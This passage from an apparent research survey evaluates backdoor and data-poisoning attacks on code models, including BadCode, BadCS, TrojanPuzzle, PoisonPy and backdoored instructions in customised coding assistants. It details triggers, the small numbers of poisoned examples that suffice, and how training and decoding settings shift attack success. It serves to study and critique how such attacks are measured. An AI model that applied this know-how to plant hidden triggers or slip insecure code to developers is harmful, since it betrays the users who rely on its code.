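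The choice of suffix also favours BadCode. Sun and colleagues tried five suffixes for each word on CodeBERT, and the table's results match the best of the five. The average over all 15 suffixes is 17.9%, still well ahead of the rerun's 29.3% average. But the clean-model references are averages over the five suffixes. The reference for `wb`, the suffix behind the 10.4% result, is only 41.8%, so its gain is 31 points instead of 36.

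### Why the target word sets the poisoning rate

Experimenters who poison every function whose comment contains the target word cannot choose the poisoning rate separately, because it equals the share of comments that contain the word. BadCode's rates therefore range from 5.1% for "data" to 11.9% for "return". When two target words are compared this way, a difference in results may be partly due to their different poisoning rates.

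Sun and colleagues separate the two by poisoning only some of each word's functions. Poisoning half the "return" functions gives a poisoning rate of 5.9%, close to the 6.2% from poisoning all the "file" functions, but the ANRs are 27.7% and 10.4% respectively. Poisoning half the functions for each word gives much closer ANRs of 21.9% for "file", 26.2% for "data" and 27.7% for "return", even though the poisoning rates range from 2.5% to 5.9%.

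The share of a word's functions that carry the trigger thus seems to matter more than the share of the whole corpus that does. This is probably because every unpoisoned "file" function also trains the model to match "file" queries with code that lacks the trigger. The evidence covers only three words, each with a different suffix.

*BadCS* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) inserts a keyword into queries that did not contain it, so the keyword's frequency does not limit the poisoning rate. It poisons 10% of the training data, about 25,200 Python examples, with the keyword `pyx2obj`, which occurs in only 0.1% of queries and which few developers would ever search for. The paper also tests common words on BiRNN and the Transformer, and "file" works about as well.

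### BadCS and a reversed result

BadCS combines data poisoning with model poisoning. It adds poisoned data and changes the training process so that the victim model imitates a clean model on ordinary queries and gives extra weight to triggered code when the keyword appears. For comparison, Qi and colleagues also ran an attack that only poisoned the data, with randomly chosen examples and ordinary training.

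The table compares the ANRs from their Python experiments with Wan and colleagues' results for "file". All the experiments use fixed logging code, though the exact lines differ.

| Victim model | Plain poisoning, Wan and colleagues | Plain poisoning, Qi and colleagues | BadCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | 4.4% | 41.3% | 0.11% |
| Transformer | 7.9% | 33.7% | 0.10% |
| CodeBERT | 29.1% | 7.6% | 0.22% |
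| GraphCodeBERT | not tested | 4.8% | 0.31% |

An ANR of 0.10% would be first place in a list of 1,000. BadCS's ASR@5 for these four models ranges from 92% to 100%, while plain poisoning stays below 10%. (The formula in the paper counts only ranks below five, which would be the top four.)

The two columns for plain poisoning show different models to be vulnerable. Wan and colleagues concluded that CodeBERT is relatively robust because it was pretrained on a large amount of code, but in Qi and colleagues' experiment, the two pretrained models are by far the easiest to attack. The studies use different keywords, poisoning rates and training data. Their search models also differ in quality, with BiRNN reaching a clean MRR of 0.19 in one study and 0.59 in the other. Wan and colleagues' conclusion therefore reflects their setup more than a general property of CodeBERT.

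Much of BadCS's effectiveness comes from its choice of data. It pairs queries with unrelated code, then adds the keyword and the trigger, so the model has little else to link the query to the code. With ordinary training, this pairing alone raised the ASR@5 from almost zero to 92.9% for BiRNN and nearly 100% for the Transformer.

### Where the snippet starts

Raising code from halfway down the search results is a severe test of an attack, but an attacker is unlikely to need to do this. An attacker would normally add the trigger to malicious code that does what the user is searching for, and such code would already rank fairly high. In an example from Sun and colleagues, vulnerable code moves from 13th place to first.

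Another test used snippets that started in 11th place, just outside the ten results that a search tool might show. BadCode's ASR@5 was 40.1%, compared with an average of 1.6% for snippets that started halfway down the ranking. Its ASR@10 was 78.8%, and that of logging code was 64.9%, but a snippet in 11th place needs to rise only one position to count. An unpoisoned model might also move many of these snippets up a place when someone changes a name, and the paper reports no clean-model results for this test.

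Later papers describe the usual starting rank differently. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* and *Securing Code Understanding* refer to snippets in the top or upper 50% of the list. If this means anywhere in the upper half, the average starting rank is about 25%, and an ANR of 20% would be a much smaller improvement than if the snippets started at the halfway point.

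*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) applies search backdoors to tools that look up existing code before writing new code. Putting the trigger in the shortest snippets worked better than putting it in random ones, because the trigger then makes up more of the code that the model encodes.

### Why ranks and classification success do not compare

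ANR is an average position, so an ANR of 11% does not correspond to an ASR of 89%. An attack can reach that average while placing almost no snippets near the top, as BadCode's ASR@5 of 1.6% shows. ASR@k resembles the ASR for defect detection more closely because both count successes, but it also depends on the starting rank, the cutoff and the length of the list, which classification does not have.

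Clean-model baselines also differ by task and metric. On Devign, an unpoisoned model gives the attacker's answer for more than half of the triggered functions. In code search, an unpoisoned model has an ANR of about 50% for snippets from the middle of the list, but an ASR@5 close to zero. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models* covers both kinds of task and sensibly reports ANR for search and ASR for defect and clone detection. An average of the two would have no clear meaning, especially since a stronger attack lowers ANR and raises ASR.

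## Measuring success when the model writes code

An attacker who targets a code-writing model usually wants it to produce insecure code that fits whatever the user is working on. Exact matching works for the repair attack described earlier, where the target is one fixed piece of faulty code, but most insecure code can take many forms. Two unsafe database queries may share little text, while a safe query and an unsafe one may differ by only two quotation marks. A person or a program therefore has to judge whether each answer is insecure.

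The choice of test prompts also matters. A request to sort a list gives a model no occasion to choose weak encryption, and an ordinary corpus of descriptions and code may contain few prompts that call for encryption. Some researchers collect prompts where the programmer must choose between a secure and an insecure option. Others choose a target unrelated to the task, such as a harmful snippet added to a correct answer, and can then use any set of programming problems.

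### Five kinds of judge

| Judge | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text match | The answer contains a particular insecure statement | The same flaw written differently; whether the statement does harm where it stands |
| Static analysis (software that inspects code without running it) | The code breaks a known security rule | Flaws without a rule; often, incomplete code |
| Running tests | The code does its job, or withstands a particular attack | Anything the tests do not try; code that cannot run |
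| Human review | The flaw is real in its context | Whatever a tired or biased reader overlooks |
| Language model | The answer looks harmful, even if it is a fragment or has an unfamiliar form | Well-disguised flaws; its verdict may also change with its instructions |

Text matching takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but its accuracy depends on the pattern. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, published in August 2026, uses one pattern for each of two vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, in which an outsider's input changes what a database query does. The paper describes its target as a query with quotation marks wrongly placed around a placeholder, but the printed pattern looks for a query joined to a variable with a plus sign. A query with the described flaw needs no plus sign, so the pattern would miss it and count a different flaw instead.

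*Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023) rejects the static analysis tools CodeQL and Bandit for evaluating generated code because they need complete code that compiles, and a model's answer is often only part of a program. Attackers can also write code to evade such tools. Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) write in *Double Backdoored* that an attack called CodeBreaker disguises vulnerabilities so that conventional tools have difficulty detecting them. Using such a tool to evaluate that attack would count many of its successes as failures.

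In the 2023 study, researchers read the generated code themselves. They trained 72 poisoned models and tested each on 33 or 34 relevant descriptions, producing 2,400 snippets. Several of them judged the snippets independently, then settled the few disagreements, which they attributed to human error. Judges testing their own attack may lean towards seeing successes, so hiding which model wrote each snippet helps.

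Tests can show more directly whether a flaw is real. SALLM, a benchmark of 100 security-related code prompts, includes tests for whether the generated code works and whether it is vulnerable. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* reports how often the generated programs pass unit tests, but it counts successful attacks by matching text patterns, so its ASR does not show that anyone could exploit the code.

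Hossen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge and told it to label an answer malicious if, for example, it runs arbitrary system commands. A second model, CodeLlama-34B-Instruct, gave similar labels, although two language models can easily make the same mistakes. The rule about system commands suits short programming puzzles, which rarely need them, but it could cause false alarms when the prompt asks for a script that manages files or processes.

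A judge that counts any vulnerability as a success also raises the clean-model reference, because unpoisoned models write insecure code too. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) cites a study by Pearce et al. that found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot. Accepting only one specific flaw gives a much lower reference but misses attack successes that take another form.

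### Early tests on a single choice

The first studies avoided most of these difficulties by testing one small decision. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) attacked autocompletion models, which suggest the next item as a programmer types. The attacks tried to make the models suggest one of three insecure choices: ECB, an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext; an outdated version of the SSL protocol for secure connections; or too few rounds of processing when a program turns a password into an encryption key.

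For the general attack, they inserted a line that requires one of these choices into 1,500 real Python files. They then measured how often the insecure option ranked first, how often it ranked in the top five, and the probability the model gave it, which they call confidence. The table shows these measurements for a model based on GPT-2, before and after data poisoning.

| Insecure option | Ranked first | In the top five | Average confidence |
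|---|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption mode | 0.0% → 100.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% | 7.8% → 88.2% |
| Outdated SSL version | 2.2% → 90.5% | 91.2% → 100.0% | 21.4% → 60.9% |
| Too few rounds for a password | 0.6% → 77.4% | 96.6% → 99.9% | 8.0% → 24.5% |

The top-five measure is nearly useless for judging the attack here, because the unpoisoned model already listed ECB among its five suggestions in every file. A paper that reported only the poisoned model's 100% would make the attack look perfect, even though poisoning had not changed this score. The figure does reflect what a programmer would see, since code editors usually display about five suggestions.

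Confidence is hard to compare between the rows. For the first two targets, the researchers removed impossible options and rescaled the remaining probabilities to total 100%. For the third, the model could choose any number in its vocabulary, which spreads the probability across many options. This is why the insecure number could rank first in 77.4% of files with an average confidence of only 24.5%.

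Schuster and colleagues also tried to confine the attack to the files of one chosen project, so an insecure suggestion in any other project's file counts as a false trigger. With data poisoning, the GPT-2 model ranked ECB first in 49.5% of the chosen projects' files and in 22.0% of other files, so the attack was poorly targeted. Training the finished model directly on poisoned files, a form of model poisoning, raised the first figure to 73.6% and lowered the second to 0.3%.

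### One answer or ten

Later models wrote whole passages, and the same prompt could produce a secure answer one time and an insecure one the next. Researchers therefore began to draw several answers per prompt. ASR@k is the share of prompts for which at least one of k answers contains the attacker's target. (In code search, the same notation refers to the top k places in a ranked list.)

Hossen and colleagues estimate it from n answers per prompt, of which t contain the target:

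ASR@k = the average, over all prompts, of 1 − C(n − t, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n all lack the target. With k = 1, the formula reduces to the share of all answers that contain it.

Suppose two poisoned models each write ten answers to the same four prompts, and a judge counts the insecure ones.

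| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure answers to prompt 1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Insecure answers to prompt 2 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Insecure answers to prompt 3 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Insecure answers to prompt 4 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| ASR@1 | 10% | 10% |
| ASR@5 | 44% | 24% |
| ASR@10 | 75% | 25% |

Models A and B both write insecure code in 10% of their answers, but model A's ASR@10 is three times as high. ASR@10 is the share of prompts for which at least one of ten answers is insecure, and model A's insecure answers are spread over three prompts, while model B's all come from one. Nobody can calculate ASR@10 from ASR@1, the success rate for a single answer, without knowing how the insecure answers are distributed across prompts. A developer who takes the first answer faces a 10% risk with either model.

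In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) took 40 Python files for each of four vulnerabilities, cut each file off just before a secure function call and let the model continue. They drew 50 completions at each of three temperatures, which control how much the completions vary, and checked whether any of the first k contained the target flaw. They reported the highest of the three results, which slightly favours the attack.

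The TrojanPuzzle paper compares three attacks that differ in how openly the insecure code appears in the training data. On a model with 350 million parameters, with 0.2% of the training files poisoned, the most open attack succeeded on 41.9% of prompts when the model gave ten answers per prompt and 56.9% when it gave fifty. TrojanPuzzle, the most hidden attack, succeeded on 20.4% and 38.5%. The open attack's success rate was therefore about twice TrojanPuzzle's with ten answers, but only about one and a half times as high with fifty.

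The clean-model reference also rises with k. Before any fine-tuning, the model already produced the target flaw for two of the four vulnerabilities. Averaged over all four, it produced the flaw for 3.75% of prompts with ten answers per prompt and 5.6% with fifty. These rates are low because the researchers accepted only one specific form of each flaw. The rates come from the original model, and fine-tuning it on clean files could have changed them.

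Path traversal is a vulnerability that lets a user reach files outside the intended folder. The original model's rate for it was 2.5% with one answer per prompt and 12.5% with either ten or fifty. The insecure answers came from the same five of the 40 prompts, much as they do for model B. If every answer had had the same independent 2.5% chance of containing the flaw, fifty answers would have produced it for about 72% of prompts.

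### PoisonPy, Lyra and Pisces

Other researchers built or borrowed small collections in which every description involves a choice that an attack could target. *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* introduced PoisonPy, a dataset of 823 pairs, each with a short description and a Python snippet. The snippet is insecure in 255 pairs, and each of these also has a secure version for the same description. An experimenter can start with only secure code and swap in insecure versions a few at a time.

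The attack leaves the descriptions unchanged, and anyone who asks for something similar to a poisoned example may receive insecure code. Because the attack has no trigger, it is data poisoning but not strictly a backdoor.

The test set has 100 descriptions, divided among three groups of vulnerabilities. With 20 poisoned examples, or 2.9% of the training data, the ASR ranged from 11.8% to 33.3% for CodeBERT and from 33.3% to 41.2% for CodeT5+, depending on the group. The unpoisoned models wrote no vulnerable snippets. Each group has 33 or 34 test descriptions, so one snippet changes the ASR by about three percentage points. For example, CodeT5+'s results for two of the groups, 33.3% and 36.4%, differ by one snippet.

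According to the paper, a successful attack must produce code that is both correct and insecure, but its attack success rate (ASR) measures only whether the code is insecure. To assess correctness, the paper reports the character-level similarity between the generated code and a reference solution. This similarity averaged between 46% and 48% for CodeBERT and CodeT5+, both before and after poisoning. A similarity score cannot show whether any particular insecure snippet would work.

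Lyra and Pisces contain descriptions of Python and Java programs, respectively, with built-in database queries. Each dataset has 1,600 examples for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing, all crowdsourced and manually checked for quality. *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses both to test the DeCE defence. The triggers include a meaningless word in the description, and the target is code with an SQL injection flaw. An output counts as a successful attack if it contains the target code.

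When 5% of the training examples contained the meaningless word once, CodeT5's ASR was 97.0% on Lyra and 96.9% on Pisces, compared with 18.2% and 36.0% for CodeBERT. The paper gives no ASR for unpoisoned models, but it should be close to zero for such an unusual target.

The number of test examples is unclear. The researchers write that they added the trigger to every test example, which would be 200 for each corpus. But all the ASRs for the meaningless-word triggers on undefended models correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 165 for Lyra and 197 for Pisces. The remaining examples may have had no suitable place for the flaw. If so, the Lyra test is noticeably smaller than the Pisces test, although the published splits are the same size.

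### Trigger phrases in HumanEval problems

The studies so far tested small models that complete code or translate short descriptions into code. Hossen and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models, which have learned to follow written requests. They fine-tuned three models of about seven billion parameters on 16,393 Python examples. Of these, 81 (0.5%) contained a trigger sentence asking for clean and beautiful code, followed by an unusual tag. The answers in those examples solved the task but also included an unrelated harmful snippet.

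Hossen and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems with unit tests, as their test set. Researchers normally use it to measure programming ability. Aghakhani and colleagues, for instance, used it only to check whether poisoning had harmed the model. Hossen and colleagues added the trigger sentence to every problem and drew ten answers to each. They report pass@1, the share of answers that pass the unit tests, alongside ASR@1.

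| Model | ASR@1 with trigger | ASR@1 without trigger | pass@1 with trigger | pass@1 without trigger | pass@1, unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 86.3% | 0.8% | 40.5% | 40.3% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 81.7% | 0.7% | 56.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 76.9% | 0.5% | 40.3% | 45.2% | 44.1% |

The second column gives the false trigger rate, which is how often the poisoned model produces the harmful snippets without the trigger. Many studies of other tasks omit this measure. The rate is below 1% for all three models. The paper calls it a baseline, but there is no comparison with a clean model. That probably matters little here, because a clean model is unlikely to add malware when someone asks for beautiful code.

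The pass@1 figures for triggered prompts need more careful interpretation because, for safety, the researchers commented out the harmful snippets before running the tests. Special tags around each snippet made this easy. The figures therefore show that the rest of the answer works, not that the whole program would run normally with the harmful part active.

In another version of the attack, the training examples had harmful code embedded in the answer, and CodeLlama 7B's pass@1 fell as low as 32.9%. The researchers attribute such drops to how they disabled the snippets, which can damage the surrounding code if the model puts the tags in unexpected places. Part of the apparent drop in quality may therefore come from the measurement.

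An attacker wants answers that both work and contain the harmful snippet, but the paper doesn't report how many do both. If the two rates for CodeLlama, 86.3% and 40.5%, describe the same answers, then between 26.8% and 40.5% of answers meet both conditions. The lower bound is the amount by which the two rates together exceed 100%, and the upper bound is the smaller rate. The true share depends on whether the model adds the snippet more often to answers that work or to those that fail.

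HumanEval suits this attack because the target has nothing to do with the problem. It would be a poor test for PoisonPy's kind of attack, since few of its puzzles involve passwords, databases or files. Hossen and colleagues tested a second attack, triggered by the topic of the request instead of a phrase, on a separate set of 200 instructions they wrote about managing an operating system. They kept only instructions whose wording differed enough from the training examples, which reduces the risk of counting memorised answers. With 1% of the data poisoned, ASR@1 ranged from 75.5% to 86.7%.

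### Customised models in 2026

*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* tests much more capable models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large 3. The backdoor is in the hidden instructions of a customised assistant and involves no retraining, but researchers can measure it in the same way as a backdoor learned in training.

For code generation, the study targets SQL injection and cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an outsider put malicious code into a web page. With the backdoored instructions, the average ASR over the four models was 57.5% for SQL injection and 88.7% for cross-site scripting. The study also tests the same triggered prompts with ordinary instructions, a proper clean reference, and the ASR was 3.1% for SQL injection and zero for cross-site scripting. Nearly all of the measured effect therefore comes from the backdoored instructions, though the doubt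 about the SQL pattern remains.

GPT-5.4 reached 100% for cross-site scripting and 75% for SQL injection, while Mistral Large 3 reached 60% and 30%. All four models ran at temperature zero, which minimizes variation in their answers. These figures therefore resemble ASR@1, but they don't measure how often insecure answers would appear with more varied sampling.

The test sets appear to be very small. The researchers selected 47 of SALLM's 100 prompts for vulnerability detection and 72 for writing comments. For code generation, they used SALLM prompts for the two vulnerabilities and collected 5,420 more samples from GitHub. Yet almost all the ASRs in the main comparison are multiples of 1/40 for code generation and of 1/27 for the other two tasks, which suggests that each was measured on only 40 or 27 inputs. For vulnerability detection, setting aside the 20 prompts that the study uses for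 validation leaves 27 of the 47.

If GPT-5.4's 75% means 30 successes in 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mistral Large 3 is too large to be chance, but chance could easily explain ten-point differences between attacks or models.

The study also uses CWEval, a benchmark of 119 security-related programming tasks in five languages. CWEval tests programs by running them, so it would be a good way to check generated code. But the study uses only the 94 tasks in languages other than Python, and only for vulnerability detection and comments. Its evidence that the attack works across languages therefore does not cover code generation, and is based on 19 to 31 tasks per language.

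None of these designs tests a coding agent that edits a whole project over many steps. An agent may run its own code, notice a problem and rewrite it, so ASR measured on single answers could overstate the final harm. But an agent also makes many more choices than a model that answers one prompt, and a single insecure choice may be enough to cause harm.

### Whether developers accept the code

The attack success rate (ASR) measures how often the model writes vulnerable code, but that code reaches a product only if a developer keeps it. Oh and colleagues studied whether developers keep such code, using 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts. Each developer was asked to encrypt data, query a database and look up an internet address. One group had a poisoned code generator similar to ChatGPT, another had a completion tool, and the third had no AI tool.

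Developers with the generator accepted the poisoned code 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the task. Between 70% and 100% of their solutions were vulnerable, compared with 30% to 80% for the completion tool. The generator group was also more likely to write insecure code than the group with no tool. In at least one task, every generator user wrote a vulnerable solution, but at most 90% had accepted the poisoned code, so some of the flaws must have had another source.

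People's stated trust in a tool may not predict how they use it. In an online survey before the experiment, 238 people, mostly students, reported trusting completion tools more than generators, but in the experiment the generator led to more vulnerable code. The survey and the experiment had different participants and settings, but the result is a reason to observe developers at work instead of asking them which tools they trust.

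Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of the risk. If a model gives insecure code for 80% of triggered prompts and developers keep it 80% of the time, 64% of those prompts end with a vulnerability in the program. The developers' 80% is much less certain than most ASRs. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests ten developers per group, and eight acceptances out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 94%.

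Whether developers accept the code probably also depends on the target. A weak encryption setting looks much like a strong one, but a developer might notice an unrelated snippet that downloads a file. Hossen and colleagues did not test their harmful snippets on users and suggest doing so in future work. Their ASR of 86.3% therefore cannot simply be multiplied by the acceptance rates from Oh and colleagues' experiment.

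## How poisoning rate, dataset size and training settings change the result

Two experimenters can use the same corpus, trigger and formula and still report very different attack success rates (ASRs), because the result also depends on how many examples they poison and how they train the model. Most studies of code models vary the poisoning rate and keep everything else fixed. Wang and colleagues varied nine factors, usually one at a time, in the summarisation test described in the first section.

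By default, Wang and colleagues trained CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART on 10,000 Java functions from CodeSearchNet for ten epochs (passes over the data) with a batch size of 1, which means that each model updated its weights after every example. They chose this size because the attack worked best with it and because developers with little memory often have to use small batches. Their main results therefore come from conditions that favor an attacker.

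The researchers used three types of trigger: the fixed `if` statement from that test, dead code produced from a grammar, and snippets that CodeT5+ generated to fit the surrounding code. They turned the generated snippets into comments to keep them from affecting the program. At the lowest poisoning rates, the fixed trigger generally had the highest ASR and the generated one the lowest, but with eight poisoned functions in 10,000, CodeT5's ASR was 71.1% for the generated trigger and 51.4% for the fixed one. The generated snippets vary less than they seem to, because they all have the same comment marks around them.

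### Poisoning rate and number of poisoned examples

With 10,000 training functions, a poisoning rate of 0.01% means one poisoned function, and no attack succeeded at that rate. Between three and nine poisoned functions, the ASR rose from zero to more than 80% for every combination of model and trigger except PLBART with the generated trigger, which was still at 9.4% with ten. Above 50 poisoned functions, every combination exceeded 95%. Most earlier studies poisoned at least 1% of their data, which would be 100 functions here, so they started well above the range where the ASR changes most.

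The backdoors rarely activated by accident. For CodeT5 and CodeT5+, the false trigger rate stayed below 0.2% at poisoning rates under 1%, and it peaked at 1.2% when 10% of the data was poisoned.

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the attack failed with a training set of 10,000 functions, but all three triggers worked on CodeT5 and CodeT5+ with a set of 200,000. The smaller set contains one poisoned function and the larger contains 20. Over ten epochs, the model therefore trains on poisoned examples 10 times with the smaller set and 200 times with the larger one. Readers can't see this difference if a paper reports the poisoning rate without the training set size.

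The number of poisoned examples is not enough to predict the attack success rate (ASR) either, because some examples are much more effective than others. In one check on Devign, Lee and colleagues poisoned the 0.5% of functions that their scoring method ranked lowest, using a rewritten number as the trigger. The ASR was 60.6%, compared with 84.5% when they poisoned the same number of functions chosen at random. An unpoisoned model scores 58.1%, so the low-ranked examples had almost no effect.

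### Twenty poisoned functions in a growing dataset

An attacker may control a few functions in someone else's dataset but not its size. Half the code repositories in the Java corpus contribute at least 20 functions, so Wang and colleagues assumed that one compromised repository could supply 20. They kept this number fixed while increasing the training set from 100,000 to 300,000 functions, and then to the full 454,451.

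| Model and trigger | ASR, 20 in 300,000 | ASR, 20 in 454,451 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, fixed | 82.9% | 2.16% |
| CodeT5, grammar | 51.8% | 14.1% |
| CodeT5, generated | below 2% | 0% |
| CodeT5+, fixed | 61.1% | 2.94% |
| CodeT5+, grammar | 10.3% | 0.16% |
| CodeT5+, generated | 49% | 0.02% |
| PLBART, all three | 0% | not tested |

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that poisoning 20 of the 454,451 examples "successfully implants backdoors", which is true only in a weak sense. An ASR of 14.1%, or about 1,410 of 10,000 test functions, must come from the poisoning because chance matches are very rare on this task. The other five results are below 3%, and 0.02% is only two functions, no more than the false triggers in the same experiments. The paper's claim of more than 80% applies to the set of 300,000, where only one of the nine combinations reached that level.

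Adding clean data weakened the attack. Ten poisoned functions among 10,000 were enough for PLBART to exceed 80% with the fixed trigger, but 20 among 100,000 had no effect on it. The other six combinations all did worse on the full corpus than on 300,000 functions.

The decline was uneven. CodeT5's ASR with the grammar trigger was 10% at 250,000 functions, 51.8% at 300,000 and 14.1% on the full corpus. Extra clean data is unlikely to have caused the rise at 300,000, so chance probably played a part. The paper reports no repeated runs, and Lee and colleagues' results show that single runs can differ a lot near the point where a model starts to learn a backdoor.

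### Batch size

When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the average ASR over all models and triggers fell from more than 80% at a batch size of 1 to less than 5% at a batch size of 32. When 0.05% was poisoned, CodeT5's ASR with the fixed trigger was above 30% at a batch size of 1 and zero at every larger batch size.

Wang and colleagues explain this by counting the updates that involve a poisoned example. With ten poisoned functions in 10,000 and a batch size of 1, each epoch has exactly ten such updates, none influenced by clean data. With a batch size of 2, they write, there are five to ten, and a clean example may dilute each one.

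The lower end of that range would require the poisoned functions to share batches in pairs, which almost never happens when the order is random. The table gives the expected numbers.

| Batch size | Updates per epoch | Updates with a poisoned example, on average | Poisoned share of such an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10.0 | all of it |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10.0 | about a half |
| 32 | 313 | 9.9 | about 1/32 |

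The number of updates that include poisoned data therefore hardly changes. If the explanation is right, nearly all of the effect comes from dilution.

Larger batches also left the models less well trained. Raising the batch size from 1 to 32 cuts the number of updates over ten epochs from 100,000 to about 3,130, and the paper mentions no change in the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) to compensate. At size 32, PLBART's BLEU-4 score on clean inputs was 2.7, compared with 18.3 at size 1. It had barely learned to write summaries, so its failure to write the attacker's summary doesn't show that it resists the attack. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ stayed above 17, compared with about 19 at size 1, so poor training is a weaker explanation for their results. Training at each batch size until the models reached the same BLEU-4 score would separate the effect of batch size from that of poor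 training.

Wang and colleagues suggest that developers use larger batches as a precaution. That seems premature without such a test, especially since other researchers have planted backdoors with a batch size of 32, as described below.

### Epochs

With 5% of the data poisoned, the ASR exceeded 99% after one epoch. With 0.1%, it usually levelled off after the fourth.

With five poisoned functions, a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the number of training epochs mattered much more. The attack success rate (ASR) for CodeT5 and PLBART averaged less than 0.01% over the first three epochs and rose only later. For CodeT5+ with the fixed trigger, ASR exceeded 90% at the fourth epoch and then fell to about 25% by the tenth, so the attack would have looked strong if training had stopped at epoch four but weak under the default setting.

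Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which the model memorises the five poisoned functions whole and stops responding to the trigger in other code. They report no direct test of this, but a simple one would be to check whether the model still writes the false sentence for those five functions after it has stopped doing so for new ones.

### Rare words and long triggers

A trigger might be easier to learn if it contains a rare word, because few clean examples link that word to anything else. To test this, Wang and colleagues varied only the word that the fixed trigger prints. They tried 96 words that each occur in 0.1% to 1% of the training functions and trained a separate model for each, poisoning 0.1% of the data and using a batch size of 4.

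The rarer words had higher ASRs, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between a word's frequency and the ASR was −0.22 for CodeT5, −0.11 for CodeT5+ and −0.40 for PLBART. Squaring these figures shows that frequency accounts for about 5%, 1% and 16% of the variation in ASR. The correlation for CodeT5+ is not statistically significant, perhaps because the model's ASR was above 88% for every word.

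Wang and colleagues also conclude that rare words cause fewer false triggers, but their correlations are in the opposite direction. All three are negative, from −0.14 to −0.25, so the rarer words had slightly more false triggers. Only CodeT5's result is significant. Their tests of six symbols that never occur in the training data support the conclusion better. These symbols caused no false triggers in 16 of 18 tests and one in each of the other two. However, the ordinary words caused so few false triggers that the symbols could not have done much better.

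Longer triggers also worked better. With 0.05% of the data poisoned, the average ASR on CodeT5+ was 2.4% for triggers that printed a message of one to five words and 29.6% for those that printed six to ten. But every message used the same words in the same order, so the longer ones also contained words that the shorter ones lacked. The ordinary fixed trigger prints a single word and had an ASR of about 25% on the same model at the same poisoning rate, so the choice of words, or chance, may matter as much as length.

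### Decoding settings

Experimenters can also change the ASR after training by adjusting the temperature or using top-k sampling, which limits each choice to the k most likely tokens. With k = 1, the model always picks the most likely token.

Changing the temperature or k had little effect on well-established backdoors. With 0.5% or 5% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 94% and moved by less than one percentage point. At 0.05%, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved CodeT5's ASR for the fixed and grammar triggers. Raising k also lowered the ASR, and on average about half of the total reduction occurred between k = 1 and k = 2.

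Part of this reduction comes from how the test counts successes. The output must match an 11-word sentence exactly, so a model that picks the right word 95% of the time at each step completes the sentence only 57% of the time (0.95^11 ≈ 0.57). A summary with one word changed counts as a failure, even though it could mislead a reader just as much. Wang and colleagues recommend a high temperature as a partial protection, but a lower ASR on this test may overstate the benefit.

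### A near-constant number in pretraining

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere studied the effect of dataset size on a much larger scale, mainly in pretraining. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

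Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, while 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and about 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's. The experiments measured success by the average rise in perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is, rather than by ASR. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and the poisoned models ended above 200.

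The paper also varied the dataset size in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and its ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The researchers fitted a formula to these results, in which n is the size of the dataset and p the number of poisoned examples:

ASR = (2 ÷ n)^(0.9^p).

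By this formula, an ASR of 80% requires about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 37 in one of 100,000. Both figures are lower than the observed numbers, possibly because the printed coefficients are rounded, but they show that dataset size has only a weak effect. The learning rate mattered much more. In the datasets of 1,000, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest. Wang and colleagues did not vary the learning rate.

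The effect of batch size is less clear. GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained with a batch size of 1, but the same study planted backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B with a batch size of 32. In further pretraining experiments, the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into the same batches. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned data, and that dense packing spreads the examples over fewer updates. Wang and colleagues' explanation is similar, but this one concerns several poisoned examples sharing a batch, which rarely happens when only ten of 10,000 examples are poisoned.

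*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) proposes a mathematical reason for the near-constant number. In its simplified model of a single artificial neuron, a smaller poisoned share can still succeed if the trigger is stronger. When the share falls to a sixteenth of its original size, the trigger must be four times as strong if the neuron cannot adapt to detect it, but only twice as strong if it can. That would make dilution less effective than expected. However, dilution still has some effect in this model, and a single neuron is much simpler than a language model.

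### Later tests with other behaviours

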